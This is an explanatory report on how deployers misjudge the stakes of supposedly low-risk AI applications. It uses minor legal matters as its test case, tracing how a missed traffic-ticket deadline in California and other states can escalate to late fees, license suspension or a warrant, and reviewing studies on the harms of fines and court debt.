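# How deployers misjudge the stakes of supposedly low-risk AI applications: the test case of minor legal matters

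## What does it mean to call an AI application low-risk, and why test the label on minor legal matters?

Organizations that use artificial intelligence (AI) often sort its uses into risk tiers by how much harm each could do. Software that helps decide who gets a mortgage goes into a higher tier than software that suggests a restaurant. The tier determines how much testing, human review and record-keeping the software needs. Calling an application low-risk means putting it in a tier with few safeguards because the organization expects its errors to be rare, minor or easy to undo.

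Organizations usually judge an AI application's risk by its subject or task, since that is what they know before anyone has used it. Judged this way, a parking ticket question or a court date reminder looks harmless. The European Union's AI Act draws a similar line. As Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos point out in *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026), the Act puts some AI used in the administration of justice in its high-risk tier but leaves out the AI that citizens and their lawyers use, and it is an open question whether those uses pose less risk.

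Two kinds of organization make these judgments. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market. A deployer uses the system, and might be a court, a city parking department or a company that helps people fill in legal forms. One organization can be both, as OpenAI is when someone types a question about a speeding ticket directly into ChatGPT. In that case, no court or legal-aid office decides how careful the answer should be.

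### Risk, stakes and the single label

Risk, in its simplest form, is the probability of an error times the severity of its result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city's chatbot tells 1,000 people the deadline for responding to a parking ticket. All of them act on the date they get, and 20 of the dates are wrong. Eighteen of those 20 people pay a $50 late fee. The other two already had unpaid tickets, and for them the missed deadline leads to a suspended license and a lost job, which costs them $20,000 each.

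If an error has a 2% chance of happening, it will affect 20 of every 1,000 users. Eighteen of them lose $900 between them and the other two lose $40,000, so the expected loss is about $41 per user, and two people bear 98% of the total. A city that considers only the usual $50 loss would put the expected loss at $1 per user.

A single risk tier for "parking tickets" gives every case the same rating. If the city picks "low", the rating is about right for 998 of its thousand users and badly wrong for the other two. If it picks "high", it burdens the 998 with safeguards they don't need for a simple question, and it may well decide that the chatbot is not worth the trouble. Neither label shows how much the outcomes vary.

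A user's stakes are what that person could lose if the system errs, including later consequences. Kieslich and colleagues expect the effects of legal AI to vary greatly with a person's money, knowledge of the legal system and access to justice, none of which a subject heading records. They also raise an older criticism of risk assessment, that context disappears when assessors reduce risks to established metrics. This criticism is an argument, not a result of their survey, but it applies to some extent even to the $41. A night in jail has no agreed price, so an average that includes one depends heavily on the value the analyst chose for it.

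The two costly cases in the example resulted from a consequence chain, a sequence in which each event makes the next, usually worse, event possible or more likely. The severity a deployer assigns to an error therefore depends on how much of the chain they count. An assessor who counts only the late fee will judge the chatbot's errors trivial, even though their assessment of the fee itself is correct.

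It is also easy to overcount harm by including errors that people would have made without the tool. Measuring the harm the tool adds requires a no-tool baseline, an estimate of what would have happened to the same users without the AI system. If 50 of the thousand people would have misread their tickets and missed the date anyway, a chatbot that misleads 20 has cut the number of missed dates by 30. If only five would have missed it, the chatbot has added 15. Even when the total falls, the chatbot may mislead people who would have met the date without it.

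For legal chatbots, nobody has a firm figure for this baseline. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, consider it unclear whether chatbots leave people better off than they would be with no help.

### Why minor legal matters

Minor legal matters include parking and traffic tickets, filing deadlines, court dates and small debt claims. The most obvious reason to test risk tiers on them is that there are so many. The National Center for State Courts estimated that 29.9 million of the 63.3 million cases filed in U.S. state courts in 2021, or about 47%, were traffic cases. The share has barely changed since. The Center's Court Statistics Project put it at 47.0% for 2022, and its *2022 Caseload Highlights* gives a total of 64.6 million cases for that year, which makes about 30 million traffic cases. For 2024 the share was about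 46%, according to the State Justice Institute's *Court Statistics Project Releases Data*.

These counts cover non-criminal violations, including speeding, parking and breaches of local ordinances. Some published figures are larger, mostly because they include drunk driving and other traffic crimes. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *State Courts Play a Key Role in American Life* (2024) puts traffic at 57% of filings in 2022 with those crimes and 48% without them. The traffic caseload in 2022 was still 29% smaller than in 2019, when state courts took in 83.2 million cases of every kind.

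Some drivers have several filings, so there are fewer drivers than filings. Even so, the Court Statistics Project reports that 29% of the public has attended traffic court over a parking or speeding ticket.

Small money claims also rose, from roughly 671,000 in 2021 to nearly 1 million in 2025 across the places that reported, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025*, which draws on about 20 states and territories. Much of the growth in civil cases comes from debt collection. A person who doesn't respond to such a claim in time can lose by default judgment, so a wrong answer about a deadline can matter here as well.

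Minor legal matters also seem to have small consequences, and for most people they do. Many drivers plead guilty, pay the fine and never see a courtroom. The same Court Statistics Project brief that calls a traffic violation "a minor inconvenience" for many individuals adds that, for others, missing court or failing to pay can bring further fines, a suspended license or a warrant. The invented example has the same pattern, with a common small loss and a less common large one under a single heading. The brief does not give a rate for the large loss.

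Answers about minor legal matters are also much easier to check than advice about a career or a marriage, because a statute, a court rule or the ticket itself normally sets out the deadline and what happens to someone who misses it. Judges in many states can reduce or waive a fine, but a checker can still mark an AI system's answer about a due date right or wrong.

Finally, the courts keep records. A docket, the court's running log of a case, shows when the defendant missed a date, when the court added a fee and when it issued a warrant. Researchers can therefore follow a case from one event to the next instead of guessing how it might unfold. The docket leaves out some of the most useful facts, however, such as whether the defendant lost a job or whether a chatbot supplied the wrong date.

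Minor legal matters are a less typical test case than they might seem, because traffic law deliberately attaches a new penalty to each missed step, and most everyday uses of AI have no such penalties. If risk tiers misjudge these matters, that would show that sorting applications by subject can go badly wrong, but not that it does so for uses like restaurant suggestions.

### Three jobs for AI

AI can advise the person who has the ticket, handle part of the court's paperwork, or detect the violation. An error has different effects in each role, and a different organization can prevent it.

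Advice is the role with the most evidence about public use. Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026) found that 24% of US adults had already used AI to answer a legal question, another 40% would consider it, and 46% of consumers would consult AI before contacting a lawyer. Clio sells software, including AI tools, to law firms, so it has an interest in telling them that their clients use chatbots first. Rose reported in *Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor* (2026) on a British survey from Uswitch, a price-comparison website, in which a smaller share, 39% of 2,000 people, would consider the bigger step of using AI in place of a solicitor. The practice seems widespread, though any one percentage is less reliable.

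One reason people ask chatbots about legal matters is that a lawyer may not be available. *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026), a column by a criminal defense lawyer, gives the example of a court notice that arrives on a Friday evening, when the lawyer's office is closed until Monday. People with a parking ticket usually have no lawyer at all. People also tend to believe what they read. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that between 63% and 70% trust the accuracy of chatbot information at least somewhat, across topics that include legal matters.

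People who ask chatbots for legal help mostly ask about their own situations. Mohseni and Spanakis (2026), in *Legal Guidance in the Wild*, classified 1,367 real chatbot conversations with legal content. In 52.1% of them, users mainly wanted advice on their own rights and options, and in 13.2% they mainly wanted procedural help, meaning concrete steps, forms or deadlines. The researchers chose a sample rich in legal material, so it can't be used to estimate how common legal questions are among all conversations. They also had no separate category for traffic tickets.

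AI answers can lead people to drop a legal matter as well as pursue it. The previous year's survey, in Clio's *2025 Legal Trends Report* (2025), covered 1,000 US adults. AI had directed 28% of those who used it for a legal problem to a lawyer and had convinced 12% that the problem was not worth pursuing. Clio suggests that this could spare law firms some unprofitable consultations. Dropping the problem helps the consumer only if the AI was right, which the survey did not check.

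A provider's view of an application's risk seems to affect the answers users get. Escher and colleagues turned 65 court decisions about people who had practiced law without a license into test conversations and ran them on 23 chatbot models released between 2023 and 2026. About 58% of the responses gave legal advice rather than general information, and newer models did so more often while referring fewer users to a lawyer. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released while its written principles still treated legal advice as a hazard, gave far less of it than Claude Fable 5, which came out after Anthropic had deleted that restriction. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence of a cause, but it is consistent with the idea that a provider's risk label determines how much care a question receives.

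The test conversations concerned immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law, so they provide little direct evidence about tickets. But four attorneys who read a sample of the transcripts identified faults that included a failure to ask for essential facts, and that finding probably applies to tickets too. If a chatbot never asks whether the user has other unpaid tickets or drives for a living, it cannot determine whether $50 or $20,000 is at stake.

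Courts used AI for paperwork on a smaller scale when last surveyed. In spring 2025, 17% of 443 judges and court staff said their court used generative AI, the kind that writes text, according to LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025). That figure is now old and leaves out simpler automation. The South Dakota Unified Judicial System's *AI Intelligence in State Courts* describes filing software under which 42% of filings never reach a human reviewer, and a Florida small claims court where AI cut the time spent reviewing filings from 15 hours a week to two or three. Errors in such software can harm people who never relied on an AI's answer. If it records a driver's payment against the wrong case, the driver still appears to owe money despite having paid correctly, and the same fault may affect thousands of files before a clerk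 notices.

Some tools both guide the user and change the court's record. People with traffic citations can use Gina, the Los Angeles Superior Court's chatbot, to pay, register for traffic school or schedule a court date. Courts sometimes treat such tools with caution. Alaska's court system planned three months for a chatbot to help residents with probate, the procedure for settling a dead person's estate, but the State Justice Institute reports that the work took well over a year because of the checking involved.

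Detection comes first. A camera reads a license plate, software links it to a speed reading or an expired meter, and a ticket goes out by mail, sometimes after a person briefly checks it. If the camera misreads the plate, the ticket opens a case against someone who did nothing wrong. That person has to notice the letter, understand it and contest it in time. If the letter went to an old address, they may miss the first deadline before they know about the case.

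## How does an unpaid ticket become a suspended license or a warrant?

The consequences of missing a ticket deadline vary by state and sometimes by county, so this section follows one kind of ticket in California. We chose California because its rules are well documented and lawmakers have changed several of them since 2021. The ticket is for an infraction, an offense that carries a fine but no jail time, such as ordinary speeding.

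### The ticket and the first deadline

Police generally have to release a driver stopped for an infraction once the driver signs a written promise to appear in court, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Infractions* (2026), an analysis of a bill on arrest warrants. Breaking that promise is a separate offense, more serious than the violation on the ticket. Drivers can easily miss this if they mistake the signature for a receipt.

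The ticket gives a date by which the driver must respond. The court also mails a reminder with the amount owed and the driver's options, but the reminder can take 30 days or longer to arrive, according to California Courts' self-help guide, *Traffic tickets in California*. Police have up to a year to file charges. If they file after the court date printed on the ticket, the court mails a new date to the address on the ticket, according to Sacramento Superior Court's *Traffic Court FAQs*. A chatbot that reads the date from a photograph of the ticket may therefore give a date that the court has since replaced.

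The driver has several options before the deadline. Paying the ticket ends the matter but counts as a conviction. A driver with a broken taillight can fix it, show proof of the repair and pay a small fee, and anyone who disputes the ticket can ask for a trial. People who can't afford the fine can ask the court for a lower amount, more time, a payment plan or community service. All of these options require the driver to act in time, but the deadline passes without anyone at the court making a decision.

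Most drivers don't have to go to court unless they want to contest the ticket. Some violations do require an appearance, and in Sacramento a driver with one of those tickets can't pay it without appearing first. The right answer to "Do I have to go to court?" therefore depends on the violation. If a chatbot says no to a driver who must appear, it puts that driver at risk of a warrant.

Parking tickets are usually handled differently. Sacramento's traffic court refers people to the agency that issued the ticket and hears appeals of the agency's final decision for a $25 filing fee. The state can take an overdue parking penalty out of a tax refund or lottery winnings, but an ordinary parking ticket involves no signed promise to appear. Going from a parking ticket to a suspended license, as in the earlier invented example, would therefore be much less likely in California than going from a speeding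 ticket to a suspended license. A deployer that puts both in one "tickets" category is combining cases with different worst outcomes.

### From $100 to $490 to $815

Even a driver who pays on time owes far more than the base fine. In *Not Just a Ferguson Problem*, Bender, Bingham and colleagues (2015) itemize the bill for failing to carry proof of insurance. The base fine was $100. State and county charges that rise with the base fine added $310, and flat fees added $80, for a total of $490. Missing the first deadline added another $325, which brought the total to $815.

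Drivers could owe the $325 for missing the initial deadline to appear or pay, even if they had never asked for a hearing. Bender and colleagues wrote for legal aid and advocacy groups that wanted the system changed, but they took the amounts from statutes and the courts' own schedule.

California has since changed two of the late charges. It abolished the $15 failure-to-appear fee from January 1, 2022, and made unpaid balances uncollectible, according to San Bernardino Superior Court's *Assembly Bill 177* (2021). In a larger change, it cut the maximum late fee, which it calls a civil assessment, from $300 to $100 on July 1, 2022, and cancelled the outstanding debt from earlier assessments, according to San Mateo Superior Court's *Implementation of Assembly Bill 199* (2022).

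The table compares the 2015 bill with one calculated from the fees Sacramento Superior Court now publishes. The court's list is unclear about when the $10 record fee applies, so the table keeps it where Bender and colleagues put it.

| Part of the bill | California, 2015 | Sacramento, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Base fine | $100 | $100 |
| Charges that rise with the base fine | $310 | $290 |
| Flat fees | $80 | $76 |
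| Total if paid on time | $490 | $466 |
| Fee for keeping the driver's record | $10 | $10 |
| Failure-to-appear fee | $15 | none |
| Late fee (civil assessment) | $300 | up to $100 |
| Total after a missed deadline | $815 | up to $576 |

The late charge has fallen by about two thirds, while the amount due on time has barely changed. County charges vary, so the difference between $490 and $466 is not evidence of a statewide cut. Still, a chatbot that repeats the well-known $815 figure today would overstate the bill in Sacramento by at least $239.

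The Vehicle Code also adds a 50% late charge when a driver hasn't paid within 20 days of a mailed notice, according to Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 40310*. On a $466 penalty, that would be $233. Neither Sacramento's guide nor the statewide one mentions this charge, which suggests but doesn't prove that courts rely on the civil assessment instead. An AI system that answers from the statute could give a different figure from one that answers from the courts' websites.

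### The late fee and the way back to court

Under *CA Penal Code § 1214.1* (2024), as published by Justia, a court "may" impose the civil assessment, after notice, on someone who fails to appear or pay without good cause. The law formally leaves the decision to a person, and San Mateo's court used that discretion in November 2022 to stop adding the fee. But discretion doesn't guarantee that anyone looks at the case. When the law allowed "up to $300", courts routinely charged the full $300, according to Bender and colleagues.

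A driver with a good excuse can ask the court to cancel or reduce the fee. Kern County Superior Court accepts military duty, hospitalization, a death in the family, incarceration or some other extraordinary reason, with documents to prove it. The court doesn't list wrong answers from chatbots, so a driver who relied on one would have to persuade the court that it counts as an extraordinary reason.

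In Sacramento, if a driver doesn't respond within 20 days of the civil assessment notice, the court enters a civil judgment for the whole amount and refers the debt to a collection agency. After that, the driver can't go back to court to discuss the case. An error about the original due date is therefore fairly easy to fix during those 20 days and much harder to fix afterwards, even though the sum owed may be the same.

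Orange County Superior Court's *Failure to Appear / Failure to Pay* warns that collection can include levies on bank accounts, seizure of tax refunds, and wage garnishment, in which an employer hands over part of a worker's pay.

### Conviction on paper

Missing the deadline can also lead to a conviction without a hearing. When a driver fails to appear on a traffic infraction, California law allows the court to proceed as if the driver had chosen a trial by written declaration, in which a judge decides from written statements. A driver who doesn't know about the trial won't send a statement. The Senate committee's analysis describes this as functionally a conviction in the driver's absence.

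The statute again uses the word "may", which leaves the decision to the court, but Sacramento's court tells drivers that it "will" treat a failure to appear this way. This has become standard practice there, so a deployer who read only the statute would expect more individual review than drivers get.

A driver who willfully breaks the promise to appear or willfully fails to pay a traffic fine also commits a misdemeanor, which can carry jail time even though the original infraction could not. A driver who missed the appearance date because of a chatbot's mistake can argue that the failure wasn't willful, but only if they find out about the charge and get a chance to make that case.

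Official information can understate these consequences. The statewide guide to traffic tickets warns that ignoring a ticket can lead to a late fee of up to $100, a failure-to-appear charge and an entry on the person's driving record, but it doesn't mention arrest. California Courts' *Non-traffic infractions*, a companion guide to tickets for things like walking a dog off its leash, does warn that missing a required court date can lead to a warrant. A chatbot that relied only on the traffic guide could summarize it perfectly and still omit the risk of arrest.

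### The license

Until the end of 2026, a California driver who misses a court date can have their license suspended. Under the rules described in LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 2746* (2022), a court can generally choose whether to notify the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that a driver broke a promise to appear. Once it does, the DMV must suspend the license. The human decision comes before the notice goes out, so a mistake the court misses leads to a suspension with no further check.

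To get the license back, the driver has to resolve the case so that the court can tell the DMV. The quickest way may be online. A driver counts as having appeared if they use a court's online tool to plead guilty or no contest, or to ask for a fine they can afford. The court must then immediately recall the notice it sent to the DMV.

A case that Bender and colleagues describe shows how this process can penalize someone who did nothing wrong. A woman they call Tammi learned from a DMV notice that she had lost her license over unpaid fines. A court clerk told her she owed more than $3,500 for several tickets, which she suspected her sister had received while using her identity. The clerk said she had to pay in full before she could see a judge, but her income was $850 a month. Drivers in California generally no longer have to pay before an in-person trial, which should make such a mistake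 easier to correct. A camera that misreads a license plate could put a driver in a similar position, because the resulting record would look valid to every office that later relied on it.

On January 1, 2027, California will stop suspending licenses for failure to appear and will end existing suspensions imposed for that reason. Until then, a driver whose license is suspended for failure to appear commits a misdemeanor by driving, and misdemeanors can bring up to a year in jail, according to Mental Health Advocacy Services' *Traffic Tickets & Warrants in Los Angeles County*. A charge requires the person to drive and an officer to notice, but people who need a car to get to work may well keep driving, and some may not know about the suspension.

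### The warrant and the arrest

A bench warrant is a judge's order to arrest someone, often for missing court or not paying. California's rules differ on whether a court has to issue one. Under one section of the Penal Code, a magistrate "must" issue a warrant within 20 days when a driver has signed a promise to appear, hasn't posted bail and misses the date. Under another, a court "may" issue one when a defendant fails to appear. If a driver misses an installment, the court can impose a civil assessment or issue a warrant, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 2122* (2026). Two drivers who make the same mistake can therefore face different consequences.

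Local practice matters at least as much as the wording. San Francisco stopped using warrants for infractions in 2016. By 2024, another 12 counties reportedly weren't issuing them either, though that count may include San Francisco. Sacramento still lists a warrant as a possible result of missing a date. A chatbot can't tell a California driver whether arrest is a realistic danger without knowing which county issued the ticket.

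In 2026 the legislature passed Assembly Bill 2122, which would have ended bench warrants for traffic infractions statewide. Missing court over any infraction would also no longer have been a misdemeanor. The governor vetoed the bill on September 20, so the existing rules remain in effect.

Supporters of the bill argued that warrants put people in jail for offenses that carry no jail time, and that this happens mainly to people who couldn't pay. The California State Sheriffs' Association replied that warrants give people a reason to show up, and that without them the state would tell drivers that a promise to appear means little. The committee's analysis cites research from New York City in which text reminders reduced missed court dates by 26%. That is a good reason to send reminders, but it doesn't show what would happen if a court stopped issuing warrants. The counties that have stopped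 would be a better test, but the analysis gives no figures on whether more people there now miss court.

Once a warrant exists, any officer in the state can arrest the driver anywhere, including at home or at work. Sacramento's court advises people not to wait to be arrested. They can still clear most traffic warrants by paying the amount due or appearing in court, provided they know about the warrant and can either afford the payment or get to court.

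A warrant also changes what happens at the next police stop. Officers in California normally have to release a person they arrest for a misdemeanor with a notice to appear, but an outstanding warrant is a listed exception that lets the officer decide whether to release them. The same missed date on the original ticket can lead to both a suspended license and a warrant. A driver stopped for driving on the suspended license could then go to jail, where a driver without a warrant would get a notice to appear.

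### The same mistake in other states

Alaska handles minor traffic offenses with much less risk of arrest and much less discretion. According to the Alaska Court System's *Traffic Cases (Minor Offenses)*, a driver has 30 days to respond to a ticket. If the driver misses that deadline, the court sends a warning that allows 15 more days. If the driver still doesn't respond, the court enters a default judgment. The driver then owes the fine, $70 in costs and usually a surcharge, and gets points on their license if the offense involved a moving vehicle. The state can collect the money from the yearly dividend it pays residents.

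The court's guide doesn't mention a warrant in this sequence. A clerk or judge also has little chance to notice that something has gone wrong, because the driver's failure to respond is enough for a judgment. The driver's protections are the 15-day warning and a two-year period for asking the court to set the judgment aside. To do that, the driver must show either that proper notice never came, or both a good reason for not responding and a defense that could win at trial. Giving the court a bad address doesn't count as a lack of notice.

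California and Alaska thus differ in both the likelihood and the severity of the next step after an unpaid ticket, and a single severity rating would merge the two. The next step is nearly certain in Alaska but fairly mild and reversible, while in much of California it is less certain but, at worst, is an arrest.

Other states have limited particular steps. *After Ferguson, States Struggle to Crack Down on Court Debt* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2015) reported that Missouri passed a law that year barring courts from jailing people merely for failing to pay a minor traffic fine and capping the combined fine and fees at $300. The city of Ferguson withdrew 10,000 old warrants as a result. Some states have stopped suspending licenses over unpaid fines. Most still allow suspension for failure to appear, so in those states a driver who can't pay may be safer going to court without the money than staying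 away. Advice that doesn't distinguish between failing to pay and failing to appear could do real damage there.

The size of the first bill also differs. *Reimagining Traffic Fines and Fees* (Woods, 2024) gives the example of a Michigan ticket for driving 11 to 15 miles per hour over the limit. The base fine was $31 to $59. The state added a $40 surcharge and recommended court costs of $35 to $53. The total was $106 to $152, roughly three times the base fine, compared with almost five times in the California example.

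Woods warns that drivers often still risk arrest where a state treats traffic violations as civil matters instead of crimes. In many states, unpaid traffic debt can lead to arrest and jail even when the violation itself was entirely civil. A deployer who gives civil legal questions fewer safeguards than criminal ones would leave those drivers with too few.

For a chatbot that serves the whole country, one wrong date therefore has no single cost, even among drivers whose own circumstances are identical.

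### Debt claims

A consumer debt can escalate in a similar way, even though it doesn't begin with an offense. A lender, or a company that has bought the debt, sues over a debt such as an unpaid credit card bill. The court papers set a deadline for the person to answer. If they miss it, the creditor can ask for a default judgment and, once it has one, seek an order to garnish their wages.

In a debt lawsuit, the deadline passes automatically, but the creditor has to request the later steps, and it has little reason to look for a mistake in its own favor. A judge or clerk may check the paperwork before entering the judgment, but if the person hasn't answered the lawsuit, they have only the creditor's account of the debt. The person can usually ask the court to set the judgment aside, within a limited time and for a good reason. Many people could miss that chance too, because the first sign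 they notice may be a smaller paycheck.

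## How often do minor matters escalate, and how much harm follows?

To estimate the harm from a wrong answer about a ticket, a deployer needs to know what share of cases reach each step of the consequence chain and how much harm that step does to the people involved. Statutes and court guides list what a court may do after a driver misses a date, but not how many drivers end up with a warrant or how many of those drivers lose their jobs.

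Researchers have counted suspended licenses and, in a few states, jail bookings. They know much less about the share of tickets that lead to either. Some studies have found real harm, while a large study of five states found almost none.

### Millions of suspensions, fewer people

In 2015, Bender and colleagues reported that more than 4 million Californians, over 17% of the state's adults, had a suspended driver's license for failing to appear in court or pay a fine. They counted 4,289,995 suspensions and 69,906 reinstatements from 2006 to 2013, a reinstatement rate of 1.6%. California has since stopped suspending licenses over unpaid fines, so these figures no longer describe the state.

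Even in 2015, these figures didn't measure the chance that a ticket would lead to a suspension. The 4 million included people who had lost their licenses years earlier, so that total depends on how long suspensions last as well as how many begin. If a state suspends 100,000 drivers a year, about 100,000 people are without a license at any given time if each suspension lasts one year, and about a million if each lasts ten. A driver with a new ticket runs the same risk of suspension in both cases.

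The 1.6% compares two totals from the same eight years and doesn't follow individual drivers from suspension to reinstatement. A driver who lost a license late in 2013 had hardly any time to get it back before the period ended. Still, timing alone can't easily explain so few reinstatements, and many of these drivers probably went without a license for years.

North Carolina has newer and more detailed counts. Crozier and Garrett (2020), in *Driven to Failure*, found 1,225,000 active suspensions for failing to appear or pay, and equated that to one in seven adult drivers in the state. The Poverty Research Project's *The Epidemic of Driver's License Suspensions in North Carolina* (2026) puts the number at more than 2.8 million in November 2024. But Duke University estimated that only about 900,000 people had such suspensions in January 2025, an average of about three each. Two counties had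 more suspensions than adult residents. If some drivers in the 2020 count also had several suspensions, the one-in-seven figure was too high.

Missing court leads to more license suspensions in North Carolina than missing a payment. Of the suspensions in the 2020 count, about 827,000 were for failure to appear, 263,000 for failure to pay and 135,000 for both, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary of *Driven to Failure*. Drivers also took longer to resolve suspensions for failure to appear, more than four years on average compared with about two and a half for failure to pay, according to Duke figures that the Poverty Research Project cites. A chatbot that gives a North Carolina user the wrong court date therefore exposes them to the more common and longer-lasting kind of suspension.

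A deployer can't estimate a county's suspensions by applying a statewide rate to its number of tickets. Crozier and Garrett found no association between suspensions and either traffic stops or traffic court caseloads. Cumberland County has about a third of Wake County's population but 61,000 more suspensions.

Many of these drivers may never have known about the deadline they missed. Duke researchers mailed surveys to suspended drivers in Wake County, using the same addresses as the courts, and a third came back as undeliverable. People with outdated addresses are more likely to get suspended, so the share of bad addresses among all ticketed drivers is probably lower. Still, the returned mail suggests that many people miss court dates even when no chatbot is involved.

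### Do 42% of suspended drivers lose their jobs?

In a survey of suspended drivers in New Jersey, 42% said they had lost their jobs after losing their licenses, a figure that is widely quoted. If the suspensions had caused those job losses, unemployment would be by far the largest harm in the chain for most people.

There are several reasons to doubt the survey's result. The survey is well over a decade old and relies on drivers' own reports. The result also depends on who replied, since people who had lost a job may have been more willing to answer questions about suspensions, or harder to reach because they had moved. The survey also covers suspended drivers in general, not specifically those who missed a deadline on a minor ticket.

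More seriously, the survey had no comparison group. Some of these drivers would have lost their jobs anyway. Others may have lost the job first, fallen behind on a fine because they had no income, and then lost the license. The survey is decent evidence that many people lose both a license and a job, but it can't show how many lost the job because they lost the license.

### What an ordinary speeding fine does

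The best evidence on ordinary drivers comes from Florida. *Fines and Financial Wellbeing* (Mello 2024) linked speeding tickets from 2011 to 2015 to the credit reports of 525,646 drivers. People who get tickets differ from people who don't, so the study compared drivers who had just received one with drivers who would receive one later. The two groups' finances had followed similar paths before the first group was ticketed. This supports, but can't prove, the assumption that the paths would have stayed similar without those tickets.

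The average fine was $195. Over the next year and a half, these drivers' unpaid bills with collection agencies rose by $34 on average. Unpaid tickets almost never appear on credit reports, so the increase came from other debts, such as medical and utility bills. In effect, some drivers left other bills unpaid so they could pay the ticket.

The increase was $49 for lower-income drivers with less than $200 available on their credit cards, and $13 for higher-income drivers with more. Mello estimates that the ticket caused at least 38% of the drivers to fall behind on other bills, but this assumes a limit on how much a ticket could affect anyone. A more cautious assumption gives at least 11%.

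The tickets also affected employment. Mello had payroll records from a group of large employers that pay above-average wages and account for 20% to 25% of jobs in Florida. Three years after a ticket, drivers were 1.2 percentage points less likely to be on one of those payrolls, compared with an expected 15%, mainly because fewer drivers moved into these jobs rather than because more lost them. A rough conversion suggests that the share of drivers without any work rose by only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points.

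Suspensions don't seem to explain these results, because the effects were about as large among drivers who definitely paid. A ticket can therefore do measurable harm even when the case never escalates. An avoidable late fee of $100 or $200 is a similar loss and could have similar effects on someone with no savings, although this study didn't test late fees.

The Florida data also allow a rough check on the New Jersey survey. Up to 8% of the drivers may have had their licenses suspended for not paying. If suspensions caused 42% of workers to lose their jobs, the share of this group on the large employers' payrolls should have dropped by several percentage points. It dropped by less than one point, about the same as among drivers who paid. Some people in the group may have kept their licenses, and others may have driven illegally or quickly found similar work, so the comparison doesn't rule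 out serious losses for some of them. But 42% still looks far too high as an average effect.

### When a court forgives the debt

A randomized experiment in Oklahoma County studied much poorer people who owed much more. Researchers recruited 606 public defender clients found guilty of misdemeanors. They arranged for the court to waive everything that 295 of them, chosen at random, owed in the county's criminal cases. The other 311 got no relief. On average, participants had just been charged $725 in fees and owed another $1,780 from earlier cases.

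*Criminalizing Poverty* (Pager, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) reported that after one year, debt relief had made no difference to new charges, convictions or time in jail. But the people who still owed money faced more warrants and more debt collection.

Bing, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) followed the same people for 44 months in *The long-term impact of debt relief for indigent defendants* and got different results. The court had issued a warrant in the original case for 46% of the people without relief, and the rate was about 30 percentage points lower among those whose debts the court had waived. Relief also cut the share who had been booked into jail from 65% to 55%. It had no effect on new criminal charges, so the extra bookings among people without relief appear to have come from the debt rather than new crimes.

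The difference in jail bookings appeared only after 21 months. Oklahoma County's payment plans delay warrants for nonpayment by two years, so the first study ended before the worst consequences could occur. A deployer that checks for complaints only in the first few months after launching a chatbot could also miss such consequences.

Bing and colleagues estimate that relief prevented about 620 days in jail, assuming that each of the roughly 30 people who avoided jail would have stayed for 21 days, the county's average for all detainees. That is probably too long for people jailed only over a debt, whose average stay in Texas was 2.1 days. At that length, the total would be about 62 days.

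The Oklahoma results don't transfer directly to parking or speeding tickets. The defendants had criminal convictions, most were poor, and their average debt was more than ten times the average fine in the Florida study. The county also enforced its debts strictly. The experiment shows that court debt can cause warrants and jail by itself, but a driver who owes $100 is much less likely to be jailed.

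### Nine fine increases, almost no effect

The strongest evidence against large harms comes from *The Impact of Criminal Financial Sanctions* (Finlay, Gross and colleagues, 2023), which examines nine increases in fines and fees in Florida, Michigan, North Carolina, Texas and Wisconsin. The smallest was $17, and the largest was $6,000 over three years for drunk drivers in Texas.

Each increase began on a fixed date. A person convicted of a misdemeanor in Florida on June 30, 2004 avoided a $65 fee that someone convicted a day later had to pay. People on either side of the date should be alike in most other ways, so a sudden difference in what happens to them later is probably due to the fee. In Texas, some white and higher-income defendants had moved their hearings to before the increase, so the researchers left out cases close to the date.

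The increases roughly doubled what people owed, by $492 on average. Over the following ten years, annual earnings were $89 (0.6%) lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are inconsistent with an average loss of more than $347 a year. Convictions, housing costs and commuting by car also hardly changed. Convictions rose by 4.7% among the quarter of people with the lowest predicted incomes, but the researchers tested many subgroups, so one or two such results could appear by chance.

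This is good evidence that higher fines do little harm to the average person with a criminal conviction, but weaker evidence about rare, severe harm. Suppose one person in ten lost $20,000 during the ten years because of the higher fine. The average loss would be $200 per person per year, well within the range that Finlay and colleagues couldn't rule out.

The two studies also differ in which outcomes they measured. Finlay and colleagues counted new convictions, not warrants or jail bookings over unpaid debts. The Oklahoma experiment found no effect on new charges or convictions either, so the studies agree on the outcome they both measured. The jail bookings that Oklahoma's debts caused would mostly not show up in a count of convictions.

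### Why the results differ

Finlay and colleagues suggest that a criminal record already does so much damage to a person's prospects that a larger fine adds little further harm. The Florida speeders had no conviction from their tickets, so they had more to lose. Mello draws the same distinction. If they are right, the Florida results are the better guide to minor tickets, even though the five-state study covered larger sums and a longer period.

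The studies also tested different changes. The Florida drivers got an unexpected bill, and most of them paid it. People in the five-state study already owed money, and the increases added to their debt. In the three places with payment records, people didn't pay any more after the increase than before. Even a large debt has little immediate effect on someone's budget if they don't pay it, but paying a smaller bill can leave them without enough money for electricity. This would explain how a $195 fine could have a clearer financial effect than a $492 increase.

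The two Oklahoma reports differ because of the length of their follow-up, but short follow-up doesn't explain the null result from Finlay and colleagues, who had ten years of data. A separate study of a $200 fee in Wisconsin, one of the nine increases, concluded that the fee led to more reoffending. Finlay and colleagues concluded that it didn't, and there is no obvious explanation for the disagreement.

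Which study is most relevant to a deployer depends on what an error would do to a particular user. The Florida study best fits someone who pays an extra late fee and faces no further consequences, while the Oklahoma study better fits someone with old court debts who misses another payment. None of these studies isolates the effect of losing a license, which is the step between those two situations.

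### The chance of each step

A fairly small share of traffic tickets escalate. Florida's court clerks estimate that drivers pay more than 90% of traffic fines on time, and at most 8% of the speeders in Mello's study lost their licenses for not paying. The study included only people with no other traffic stop in the previous year, so the share who lose their licenses is probably higher among all ticketed drivers.

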